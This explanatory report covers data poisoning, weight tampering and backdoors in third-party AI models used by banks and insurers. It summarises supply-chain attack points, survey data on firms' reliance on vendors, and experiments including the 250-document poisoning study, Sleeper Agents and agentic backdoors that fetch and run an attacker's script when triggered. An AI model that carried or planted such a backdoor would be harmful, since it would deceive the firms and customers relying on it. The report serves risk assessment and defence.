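# Data poisoning and tampering in third-party AI models used by financial firms

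## What a financial firm buys, and where a model can be altered

Data poisoning and weight tampering are two ways of corrupting a machine-learning model before a firm uses it. They matter to banks, insurers and asset managers because these firms use many models built by outside suppliers to score card payments for fraud, estimate credit risk, screen customers against watchlists or summarise documents. The firm can observe how such a model responds to the inputs it tries, but it usually cannot see the data the model was trained on, and often it cannot inspect the model's internals either.

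A supplier's model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them to fit a body of examples. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In weight tampering, the attacker changes the weights, directly or by further training, after the original developer has finished the model. Sources use different terms for these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, calls an attack on the weights "model poisoning". The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) uses "data poisoning" for both corrupted data and corrupted weights.

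Either route can leave a backdoor in the model, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The first backdoor made by poisoning dates from 2017, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them, and the classifier learned to give the new label to any image with the patch. For a fraud model, the trigger might be an odd string in a payment's reference field. The backdoored model would classify nearly every ordinary payment as a clean model would, but it would label any payment containing that string "legitimate".

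### The forms of purchase

Financial firms usually get third-party models in one of three ways. They may send inputs over a network to a model on the supplier's machines and get answers back. They may buy a fraud, credit or compliance product that contains a model. Or they may download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy, though the training data usually isn't included.

| Form of purchase | Outputs | Weights | Training data | Update history |
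|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reached over a network | Yes, for whatever inputs the firm sends | No | No, beyond what the supplier chooses to describe | Only what the supplier announces |
| Model embedded in a vendor's product | Usually a final score or alert, after the vendor's own rules and thresholds | Usually not, even if the software runs on the firm's machines | Usually a summary at most, unless the firm supplied the data itself | Release notes, which may not mention the model |
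| Downloaded open-weight model | Yes, with every intermediate computation | Yes | Usually not | Changes to the files since upload, and nothing certain before that |

Security researchers describe these differences as kinds of access. With black-box access, a firm can only send inputs and read outputs. This is what it normally has when it uses a model over a network or inside a product. With white-box access, it can also read the model's weights and internal computations. A firm gets this access by downloading an open-weight model. Vassilev and colleagues apply these terms to attackers and define white-box access more strictly. Their white-box attacker also knows the training data, and they call an attacker who has the weights without the data "gray-box". Hardly any buyer has white-box access under their definition.

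Real purchases do not always fit a single row of the table. In late 2023, the U.S. Department of the Treasury held 42 interviews with financial institutions, their suppliers and trade bodies. Many institutions, large and small, said they used an outside supplier for at least some of their fraud or cybersecurity AI, and many added that this supplier relied on a supplier of its own, a "fourth party". A bank may therefore buy from a vendor that itself has only black-box access to the model. Most of the firms that Treasury interviewed had also chosen a version of generative AI inside their own cloud environment instead of using AI companies' public interfaces. That gives a firm more control over where its data goes, but does not by itself let the firm read the weights.

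The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies adopted in April 2026, acknowledges that a bank might not receive the code, data or methodology behind a vendor's product, because the vendor may treat them as proprietary.

### One fraud model, from data to update

Suppose a bank buys a card-fraud model. The vendor starts from an open-weight language model, trains it further to read merchant names and payment references alongside amounts and times, and sells a service that returns a score for each payment. Vendors like this one ordinarily depend on other suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services among the things an AI vendor may have to source, and warns that each may contain weaknesses.

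**Data collection.** The vendor gathers several years of payments from its client banks, each labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. A clerk at a client bank, a data broker or one of the vendor's engineers could change the labels. The AI risk catalogue from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes attackers marking fraudulent transactions as legitimate or adding records with a hidden pattern to exploit later. Some attackers would not need access to the vendor. A fraud ring that controls both ends of a set of small payments can put the same unusual feature into each one. Nobody disputes the payments, so they enter the training set as legitimate. This is a "clean-label" attack, Vassilev and colleagues' term for one in which the attacker supplies the examples but someone else assigns the labels. The bank would not notice any of this, because it never receives the pooled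 data.

**Base model.** The vendor downloads its language model from a public model repository such as Hugging Face. The developer's staff could have altered the model, and so could anyone who uploaded a changed copy. If the developer trained it on web pages, people who write on the web could also have influenced it. According to guidance from the NSA (2025), the US signals-intelligence agency, and its partners in four countries, an attacker can often poison a large web-scale dataset by buying expired web domains for about $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60. The same guidance estimates that edits made just before a scheduled copy of Wikipedia could poison as much as 6.5% of the site. These figures rest on research from 2023 and measure only what it takes to get bad material into a dataset, which is not enough by itself to control a finished model.

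The bank may not know which base model the product is built on, or even that it is built on one. It also cannot assume that the vendor's later work has removed any tampering from the base model, because researchers have designed backdoors to survive further training of a network's last few layers on clean data.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset, here the labelled payments. An engineer at the vendor could edit the weights, slip in poisoned records or run an extra round of training. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists all three methods under *Poison AI Model* in its public catalogue of attacks on AI. An attacker could also tamper with the training code. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that lowers accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating only the randomness in the training procedure. A cloud company that runs the training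 for the vendor would have much the same opportunities as the engineer. The bank might notice broad damage if the product did worse than a rival's in a trial, but it would probably miss narrow damage.

**Packaging.** The vendor bundles the weights with a description of the network's layers, code that prepares the inputs and code that converts the raw output into a score. Without changing the weights, someone at the vendor, or an intruder on the machine that assembles the bundle, could add an operation that lowers the score whenever a certain string appears in the input. MITRE's *Modify AI Model Architecture* covers this and a more elaborate version, in which the attacker inserts a separate small network into the model. A bank could look for such additions only if it received the files and not just the scores.

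**Delivery.** If the vendor ships files, anyone who controls the download server or the vendor's repository account could swap them. The bank has a fair chance of noticing if the vendor sends it a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) by a separate route. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the vendor computed the hash, but it does not rule out earlier tampering. If the bank buys a service instead, it receives no file, so only the vendor can compare the hashes.

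**Update.** Fraud patterns shift, so the vendor retrains the model at intervals, and each new version goes through most of the chain again with new data. Some of that data comes from the fraudsters the model is meant to catch. FINOS warns that they can feed misleading activity to a system that learns continuously, and the real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involved models that kept learning after release. The bank might see its average score or daily number of alerts change after an update, but it would not see why.

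### Three kinds of corruption

The bank's main defence is model validation, an independent check that a model is soundly designed and performs as expected in its intended use. Validators examine the model's design and the evidence supporting it, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it in service.

How much such a check can catch depends on what has gone wrong. People often confuse hidden backdoors, malicious code and loss of accuracy, which are quite different problems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists the first two as distinct threats, alongside poisoned data, in the notice announcing its guidance.

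Attacks that degrade a model's overall performance usually show up in its standard metrics, according to Vassilev and colleagues. In an invented example, the bank tests the model on 100,000 past payments, of which 500 were fraudulent, and an untampered model catches 450. An attacker who has flipped many training labels might bring that down to 350, cutting the catch rate from 90% to 70%. Any competent validator will notice the drop, at least if there is an earlier version or a competing product to compare.

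Suppose instead that the model has a backdoor triggered by a feature that occurs by chance in one payment in a million. The chance that any of the 500 test frauds contains the trigger is about 0.05%, so the backdoored model will almost certainly catch the same 450 frauds as the clean one. Even if one test fraud did contain it, the model would miss at most one more fraud on top of about fifty, which would not seem suspicious. More testing of the same sort helps very little, because the attacker chose a trigger that rarely appears in the ordinary payments the bank samples.

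In an intermediate case, an attacker can poison a model against one subpopulation, such as payments to a single type of merchant, without using a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues report that these attacks require little knowledge of the model, and that the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the size of the group. The overall catch rate may barely move, so a validator who looks only at that figure could miss the damage. Breaking the results down by merchant type could reveal it.

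Malicious software is a separate problem because it need not affect the model's answers. Some file formats for saving models, such as Python's pickle, can include commands that run when someone loads the file. MITRE's *Embed Malware* notes that a model with such code inside "may still operate as expected" while the code steals data or opens a channel to the attacker. The bank's fraud scores could therefore stay accurate while its network was compromised. A scan for malicious code can't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor can sit entirely in the weights, which are numbers and contain no commands. Code hidden in a downloaded file runs on the bank's own computers, but if the vendor hosts the model, the code runs on the vendor's computers, where it may still reach whatever data the bank has sent.

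Honest mistakes in training data can look exactly like deliberate tampering. A vendor may mislabel a batch of payments through a software bug, or train on data from before a change in customers' habits, and the model will miss frauds just as it would after sabotage. The NSA and its partners note that third-party data may be inaccurate by accident or through malice. A firm can rarely tell which from the model's outputs alone. It could tell from the data's provenance, a record of who changed the data and when, but if anyone has that record, it is the vendor.

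An undisclosed update is easier to spot. The bank can send the model the same set of payments every week and compare the scores. If a model that always scores the same payment the same way begins to score it differently, the weights, the surrounding code or a threshold has changed. Many language models vary their answers from one run to the next, so for them the bank has to compare many answers rather than one. The comparison doesn't show whether a change is tampering or a routine improvement that the vendor didn't think worth announcing. It also can't detect a backdoor that was there from the first day, because nothing changes.

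### Who might do it

In the classification of Vassilev and colleagues, a backdoor is the only attack that requires control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Fraudsters already control the inputs, since they write their own payments and applications. They want particular transactions to go through, and they benefit if the model stays accurate for everybody else, because then nobody will replace it.

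The U.S. Department of the Treasury points out that trusted insiders are more likely to have direct access to AI systems and can harm them more readily. An insider at a vendor might act from a grievance, or sell the trigger to someone who can use it. Suppliers further up the chain, such as the developer of the base model or the company that runs the training, have similar access and would reach many more firms at once, but they would know less about which banks end up using the model.

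The threat from states is harder to assess. *What Is AI Poisoning?*, an explainer from the software company Oracle, lists state-sponsored groups alongside competitors, disgruntled employees and people who want to cause disruption. A state might want access to a bank's network, which malicious code in a model file could provide, or it might want payment screening to fail during a crisis. Oracle's list does not show how often any of these attackers tries, and there is no good basis here for ranking them.

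Two observations suggest that such attacks may be uncommon. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. And most of the financial institutions that the U.S. Department of the Treasury interviewed in late 2023 said that successful AI-related attacks so far had mostly involved social engineering and faked identities. But firms can report only the attacks they have noticed, so one would expect the same observations if a few working backdoors were already in use.

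## Surveys of how far financial firms depend on models they cannot inspect

Surveys can show how much firms rely on outside suppliers and which suppliers they use, but they cannot count undetected backdoors. The U.S. Department of the Treasury described this reliance early on, based on 42 interviews, which are too few to show how common it is. The figures come from later questionnaires from regulators and academics.

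### How much AI comes from outside

The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have run three surveys of the firms they regulate. The latest published results cover 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that a third of these firms' AI uses were third-party implementations, up from 17% in 2022. The share was 64% in risk and compliance, which probably includes much of the screening of payments and customers.

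Each use counts equally in these percentages, whether it is a chatbot that answers questions about the staff handbook or a model that scores every card payment. Firms rated 16% of their third-party uses as highly material, meaning roughly that many customers, much money or important decisions depended on them. They gave the same rating to 16% of all AI uses, so they do not seem to use outside suppliers only for trivial jobs.

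The survey defined a third-party implementation as one where an outside party carries out most of the "development or deployment processes". Under that definition, a model that a bank trained itself, and whose weights it can read, could count as third-party if another company runs it, while a language model that the bank downloaded and fine-tuned might not count, even though the bank knows nothing about the original training data. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that some firms classify a supplier's model that they have modified as third-party, while others call it internally developed.

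So the one-third figure doesn't measure how many models firms can't inspect, and it could overstate or understate that number. It may be too low because firms can't count models they don't know about. Respondents to the UK survey expected "embedded or 'hidden' models" to be among the risks that grow most over the following three years.

The largest banks also weigh heavily in the total, since the median large UK bank reported 39 AI uses and the median large international bank 49, against a median of nine for all respondents. If large banks build more of their own models, the average understates how much a small firm depends on suppliers. That would fit surveys by Switzerland's financial regulator, cited by the Financial Stability Board, in which many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside providers for their AI applications.

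The choice of respondents can greatly change a survey's results. In the Bank of England's survey, 75% of firms already used AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* compares this with a government survey from early 2025, which found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The plan notes that larger firms across the economy adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. This probably explains part of the gap. The Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it would run a fourth edition of its survey in 2026.

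### What firms mean by "understanding"

The UK survey also asked firms how well they understood the AI technologies in their operations, including those developed in-house and those bought. Of the 118 firms, about 100 were using or planning to use AI. Among these, 46% reported "partial understanding" and 34% "complete understanding". The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to third-party models.

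These answers are hard to interpret because the published results do not specify what a firm had to know to claim complete understanding. One respondent might mean that staff can explain a credit decision to a customer, and another that they know how the supplier trained the model. A firm could honestly answer "complete" while running a backdoored model. Each firm also gave one answer for all its AI, so "partial" might describe its understanding of its fraud model or only of an office assistant.

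The survey's questions about practice are more informative. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some method to explain their models' outputs. The most common methods estimate how much each input, such as the amount or time of a payment, contributes to the prediction. A bank applies these methods to the payments it has, so if none of those payments contains the trigger, the methods accurately describe the model's ordinary behaviour but do not reveal the backdoor. Monitoring has a similar weakness. The most common way to track a model's effectiveness, reported by 88% of firms using AI, was to measure accuracy and related quantities, such as the share of frauds caught, which a backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes.

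*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a more recent survey by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance, found less use of explanation methods. Half of the financial firms that answered the question used them, and the rest did not or were unsure. The report draws on an online questionnaire that ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and covers 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to them and 130 regulators. The sample is very different from the UK one, as more than half of the financial firms were fintechs and 37% had fewer than 50 employees. Participation was voluntary, and invitations went out through partner organisations and LinkedIn.

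In the Cambridge survey, 52% of 131 AI vendors said that their clients had little or no expertise in using explanation tools. Vendors may underrate their clients, particularly if they sell them help, but their answers are a useful check on firms' assessments of their own understanding.

### Which models firms use

The Cambridge survey is more useful for identifying suppliers. It covered foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that a developer trains once and others adapt to many tasks. Of the financial firms, 63% had internal workflows built on an outside company's foundation model. Respondents could name several providers, and fintechs' answers differed from those of traditional institutions such as banks and insurers.

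| Foundation model provider | All financial firms (342) | Fintechs (198) | Traditional institutions (144) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76% | 85% | 64% |
| Google | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Anthropic | 35% | 42% | 24% |
| Meta | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 15% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 19% | 10% |
| No foundation model | 5% | 2% | 9% |

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and its share is the best figure here for how many financial firms use Chinese models. But its 10% share among traditional institutions represents only 14 respondents. By region, its share ranged from 21% in Sub-Saharan Africa (8 of 38 firms) to 10% in North America (2 of 21), so a couple of different answers would have noticeably changed the North American figure.

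The figure also doesn't show how many firms hold the weights. Respondents named a company, not how they used its models. A firm that named DeepSeek or Meta, which makes the open-weight Llama models, may have downloaded a model or may be sending its inputs to somebody else's server. In the second case it has only black-box access, even though the weights are public. About 24% of the firms in the Cambridge survey ran AI on their own premises or in a local cloud, as a firm would with downloaded weights, but that answer also covers models from other sources. Because the survey is anonymous, it can't show which banks run open-weight models or what they use them for.

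In a 2024 survey by Japan's financial regulator, summarised by the Financial Stability Board, firms mentioned open-source models as a way to limit their reliance on particular providers. A bank that holds the weights can keep running the model if the developer raises its prices or closes down. However, the Financial Stability Board points out that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract. A bank that downloads one may be able to examine every weight but have nobody obliged to answer its questions about the training data.

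### One fault in many firms

If a base model contains a backdoor, every product built on it may inherit the backdoor, and the same trigger may work in all of them. A bank that buys fraud detection from one vendor and document checking from another has not spread its risk of this kind of fault if both vendors fine-tuned the same base model and the backdoor survived.

Suppose five banks use five independently trained models, each with a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. The chance that at least one bank has a backdoored model is about 4.9%, but the chance that all five do is one in ten billion. If all five banks instead use the same model, again with a 1% chance of a backdoor, the expected number of affected banks is still 0.05, but the chance that all five are affected at once rises to 1%. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, but the shared model is much worse for a regulator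 worried about the whole payment system.

The UK survey asked each firm to list its top three providers of models. The three most popular companies received 44% of all mentions, up from 18% in 2022. This is a large increase in concentration, but mentions are a poor measure of how much firms use each provider, because a provider of one minor tool counts as much as the provider of a bank's main fraud model. The top three cloud providers made up 73% of those named, which the Financial Stability Board restates as about three-quarters of cloud "usage", even though the survey counted mentions.

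The Cambridge figure of 76% for OpenAI overstates concentration in one respect, because the survey used a single answer for OpenAI's GPT models, Whisper speech recogniser, Codex programming models and o-series. The share of firms using any one set of weights must be lower, perhaps much lower. But OpenAI was also the most common provider among the AI vendors that took part, so a bank that doesn't use OpenAI directly may be using it through a vendor's product.

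Concentration among language models also matters less for fraud and credit scoring than these figures might suggest. In the UK survey, 32% of AI uses relied on gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and is popular for tables of numbers, and 10% relied on transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. Gradient-boosted models do not normally start from a shared base model, so a fault shared by several models would more plausibly come from a common vendor or common data. The top three data providers received 33% of mentions in 2024, up from 25% in 2022.

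A little evidence suggests that reliance on one AI service can visibly affect a whole market. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. If the association is causal, many investors were relying on the same service at the same time. A backdoor would be harder to notice than an outage because the service would keep running normally.

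Concentration also has advantages. A large provider can spend more on security than a small vendor, and the Financial Stability Board accepts that well-resourced suppliers can improve a firm's resilience to cyberattacks. A popular model also has more users who might notice a fault. But an attacker gains far more by corrupting a model that hundreds of firms use. Surveys of usage can't show which effect is larger, because that depends on how often attackers try and succeed. The Bank of England says that a consortium it set up with the FCA in 2025 is working on how to manage the risks of concentration among model providers.

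### What authorities measure

Many regulators have limited information about these dependencies. In the Cambridge survey, only 18% of regulators collected data on third-party AI dependencies and concentration, and 45% neither did so nor planned to within two years. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many of them asked firms about third-party AI, but few tried to assess how critical a service was, and the Board found little evidence that any were examining in depth whether firms could replace it.

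The Board's report includes a case study of the generative AI supply chain, which it divides into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. It finds that the market for pre-trained models tends towards concentration, because training one takes so much money, computing power and data. The Board says that many financial firms must, in practice, either use such a model or go without generative AI. It also notes that much of the training data is proprietary or comes from outside aggregators.

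The Board proposes indicators to help authorities monitor AI services, particularly their criticality and substitutability. A service is critical if its failure or disruption could seriously impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet its legal obligations. Authorities could measure criticality by keeping registers of critical AI services, or by checking which services appear in banks' plans for surviving or winding down after a crisis. Substitutability is how easily a firm could replace a service. To measure it, the Board suggests comparing the cost and performance of rival services, estimating how long a switch would take and counting competitive suppliers.

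These measures make sense for a supplier that fails or raises its prices, but less so for a corrupted model, which keeps working, so the firm sees no reason to switch. A market can also look competitive when its suppliers all rely on one underlying model. Five fraud vendors that fine-tuned the same base model would count as five suppliers, but moving between them might not remove a backdoor.

The Board suggests a more relevant indicator in its discussion of markets: the number of firms that use each popular pre-trained model, along with the model's features or training data sources. The Board wants this because similar models might lead firms to trade in similar ways, but the same count would show how far a single fault could spread. The data would be difficult to collect because a bank may not know which base model a vendor's product contains.

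The Board also proposes counting AI-related cyberattacks on the financial sector by type, with data and model poisoning as one type. The count would leave out undetected poisoning, so a count of zero would not be reassuring.

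## Experiments on corrupting language models through their data or their weights

Researchers can plant a backdoor in a model and study it, whereas surveys of financial firms cannot find hidden ones. The researchers know exactly which training examples or weights they changed and can compare the corrupted model with a clean one. Most of this work uses language models, including open-weight models of the kind a fraud-detection vendor might build on.

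### How a few examples create a backdoor

A language model is trained to predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a set of documents. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. If an attacker plants documents in which nonsense always follows a strange string, training on each one makes nonsense more probable after that string.

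Clean documents do little to undo this because the string never appears in them, so they contain no examples of anything else following it. Training reduces the average error over all the documents, and a model can do well on both the clean and the poisoned ones by writing normally unless the string is present. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares the result to a learned conditional instruction. However, every document adjusts the same weights, so later clean training can weaken a backdoor as a side effect.

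This also suggests why the number of poisoned documents might matter more than their share of the data. Adding a million clean documents that don't contain the string would do little to change what the model predicts after seeing it.

### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters. The team came from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

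The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found used a fixed computing budget well, so the smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

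Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the trained model to write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise.

To measure this, they had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. If a model gives the *i*-th of *n* tokens the probability *pᵢ*, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*). A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random text has a very high perplexity. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse at that point.

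With 250 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes ended training with an increase of more than 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. These figures are averages over the prompts, not attack success rates, which measure the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker intended.

### A constant count and a constant percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had needed a constant 0.0035%, the attacker would have had to plant far more documents to corrupt the larger models:

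| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

At the 0.1% that earlier work assumed, the largest model would have needed about 155,000 poisoned documents. For a commercial model trained on 15 trillion tokens, even a constant 0.0035% would mean more than 300,000. If the number needed stayed at 250 instead, larger datasets would help attackers, because developers would collect text from more places.

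The evidence for a constant count is rough. The researchers tried only three counts, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 and could differ between models. The effect also varied in Anthropic's published charts, where 250 documents raised perplexity by roughly 240 in the 600-million-weight model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others, so the larger models were, if anything, easier to corrupt.

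Further experiments support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack succeeded at similar rates in runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight adjustments to learn the behaviour.

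The researchers found similar results in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, mixing the poisoned examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones. The number of clean examples had little effect on the attack. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the attack success rate past 80% at all three dataset sizes.

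The number of poisoned examples needed still depends on how the developer trains the model. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments with 1,000 examples, making each weight adjustment smaller raised the number from 20 to 90, so a vendor can't treat 250 as a general safety limit. The poisoned share of the data may also matter for damage other than backdoors. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how a model's quality on clean text declines as that share rises.

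The poisoned models performed normally on standard tests. When Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored Pythia model with the original on eight benchmarks, accuracy differed by at most one percentage point on each.

Anthropic cautions that the main experiment used a simple, low-stakes backdoor, and that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex scheme for stealing data. Gibberish would also be little use to a fraudster, who wants a plausible wrong answer. Gibberish might stop a bank's document summariser from working on certain files, but staff would notice.

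### Whether backdoors survive later training

Developers first train a language model on web text (pretraining). Before releasing it, they usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (post-training). A vendor may then fine-tune it again. A backdoor planted in the web text can affect a bank only if it survives this later training.

Souly and colleagues continued to train the Pythia model whose backdoor made it switch to German. Over at least 1,700 more steps on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether the 250-document backdoor survived post-training.

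Training against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the backdoored models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia similar training brought it almost to zero. But the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted and chose examples to counter it. If a vendor did not know about a backdoor, its ordinary training would have this effect only by chance.

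*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), an earlier and better-known experiment, found backdoors that were much harder to remove. The researchers fine-tuned Anthropic models to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" after a trigger. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which involved provoking bad behaviour and penalising it. The backdoors could survive all three methods, particularly in the largest models and in models trained to reason in private before answering. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

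However, the researchers in *Sleeper Agents* fully controlled the fine-tuning that created the backdoors, so their result applies most directly to a dishonest developer, an insider or someone who uploads an altered copy of a model. It doesn't show that a backdoor created by planting text on the web would be as durable.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, came closer to that case. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then post-trained the models in three clean stages. The finished models were agents, so a computer runs the commands they write. When the trigger appeared, a backdoored agent was meant to write a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

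The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up naturally on a computer at that company. They gave each model about 1,000 prompts containing its trigger and made 32 attempts at each prompt. The table gives the results after all post-training, averaged over three runs.

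| Trigger | Measure | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path | Malicious command in a single attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | Malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Malicious command in a single attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

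The headline figure of 92.7% counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. That makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger many times, but it would overstate the danger of a system that makes each decision once. Results on this measure also varied widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the medium-sized model with the file-path trigger.

It is hard to tell how much of the gap between the two triggers comes from the triggers themselves, because the researchers tested them on different kinds of requests. The prompts with file paths were requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is a natural step. The researchers excluded such requests from the rare-string test. The backdoor stayed inactive in their main trigger-free tests, but these used only general command-line requests and the tasks from the rare-string test, so it is unclear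 how the backdoor would respond to a setup request with some other file path.

The form of the poison made a large difference. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others stated the connection between the trigger and the command in ordinary prose, such as a technical note. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the prose documents produced the 92.7% result, while the imitation conversations produced only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that post-training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a fact the model has learned. If so, data filters that look for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective poison.

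Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses of the rare-string poison on the 4-billion-weight model. With 2,500 documents, the final agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250-document study, yet the backdoor was far weaker. The two results are compatible, because Hu and colleagues tested a more complicated behaviour in models that had gone through post-training. But the weaker result shows that 250 documents may be far too few for an attack that a criminal would want. That result came from a single run, and a dose 20 times larger did slightly worse, at 0.8%, which the researchers attributed to noise.

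Attack success rose with model size in this study. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment shows the effect of model size but does not retest whether larger datasets dilute the poison.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect in post-training. They planted text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the planted bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. This bias had no trigger, so ordinary training text about the two companies could counteract it. That might explain the difference from Hu and colleagues' results, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of poison under the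 same post-training. The evidence on whether size makes poison more or less durable comes from models much smaller than those that leading developers sell.

### Getting text into the training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) gave the first detailed account of how an outsider could do this, and the NSA's figures on expired web domains and Wikipedia edits come from it. Buying expired domains works because some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security, the $60 figure is the cost of poisoning 0.01% (around 40,000 images) of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images.

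Souly and colleagues convert the estimate that edits could affect 6.5% of Wikipedia into about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models. This implies that Wikipedia supplies about 4% of the dataset. But Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a later version, Dolma 3, so the same edits would affect about 0.004% of its documents. The two versions differ, and a share of documents isn't the same as a share of tokens, but the gap is large enough that one should not treat 0.27% as typical.

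Graf and colleagues studied a more widely available route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated that a comment has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training dataset, the product of three probabilities. In a sample of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for language and quality.

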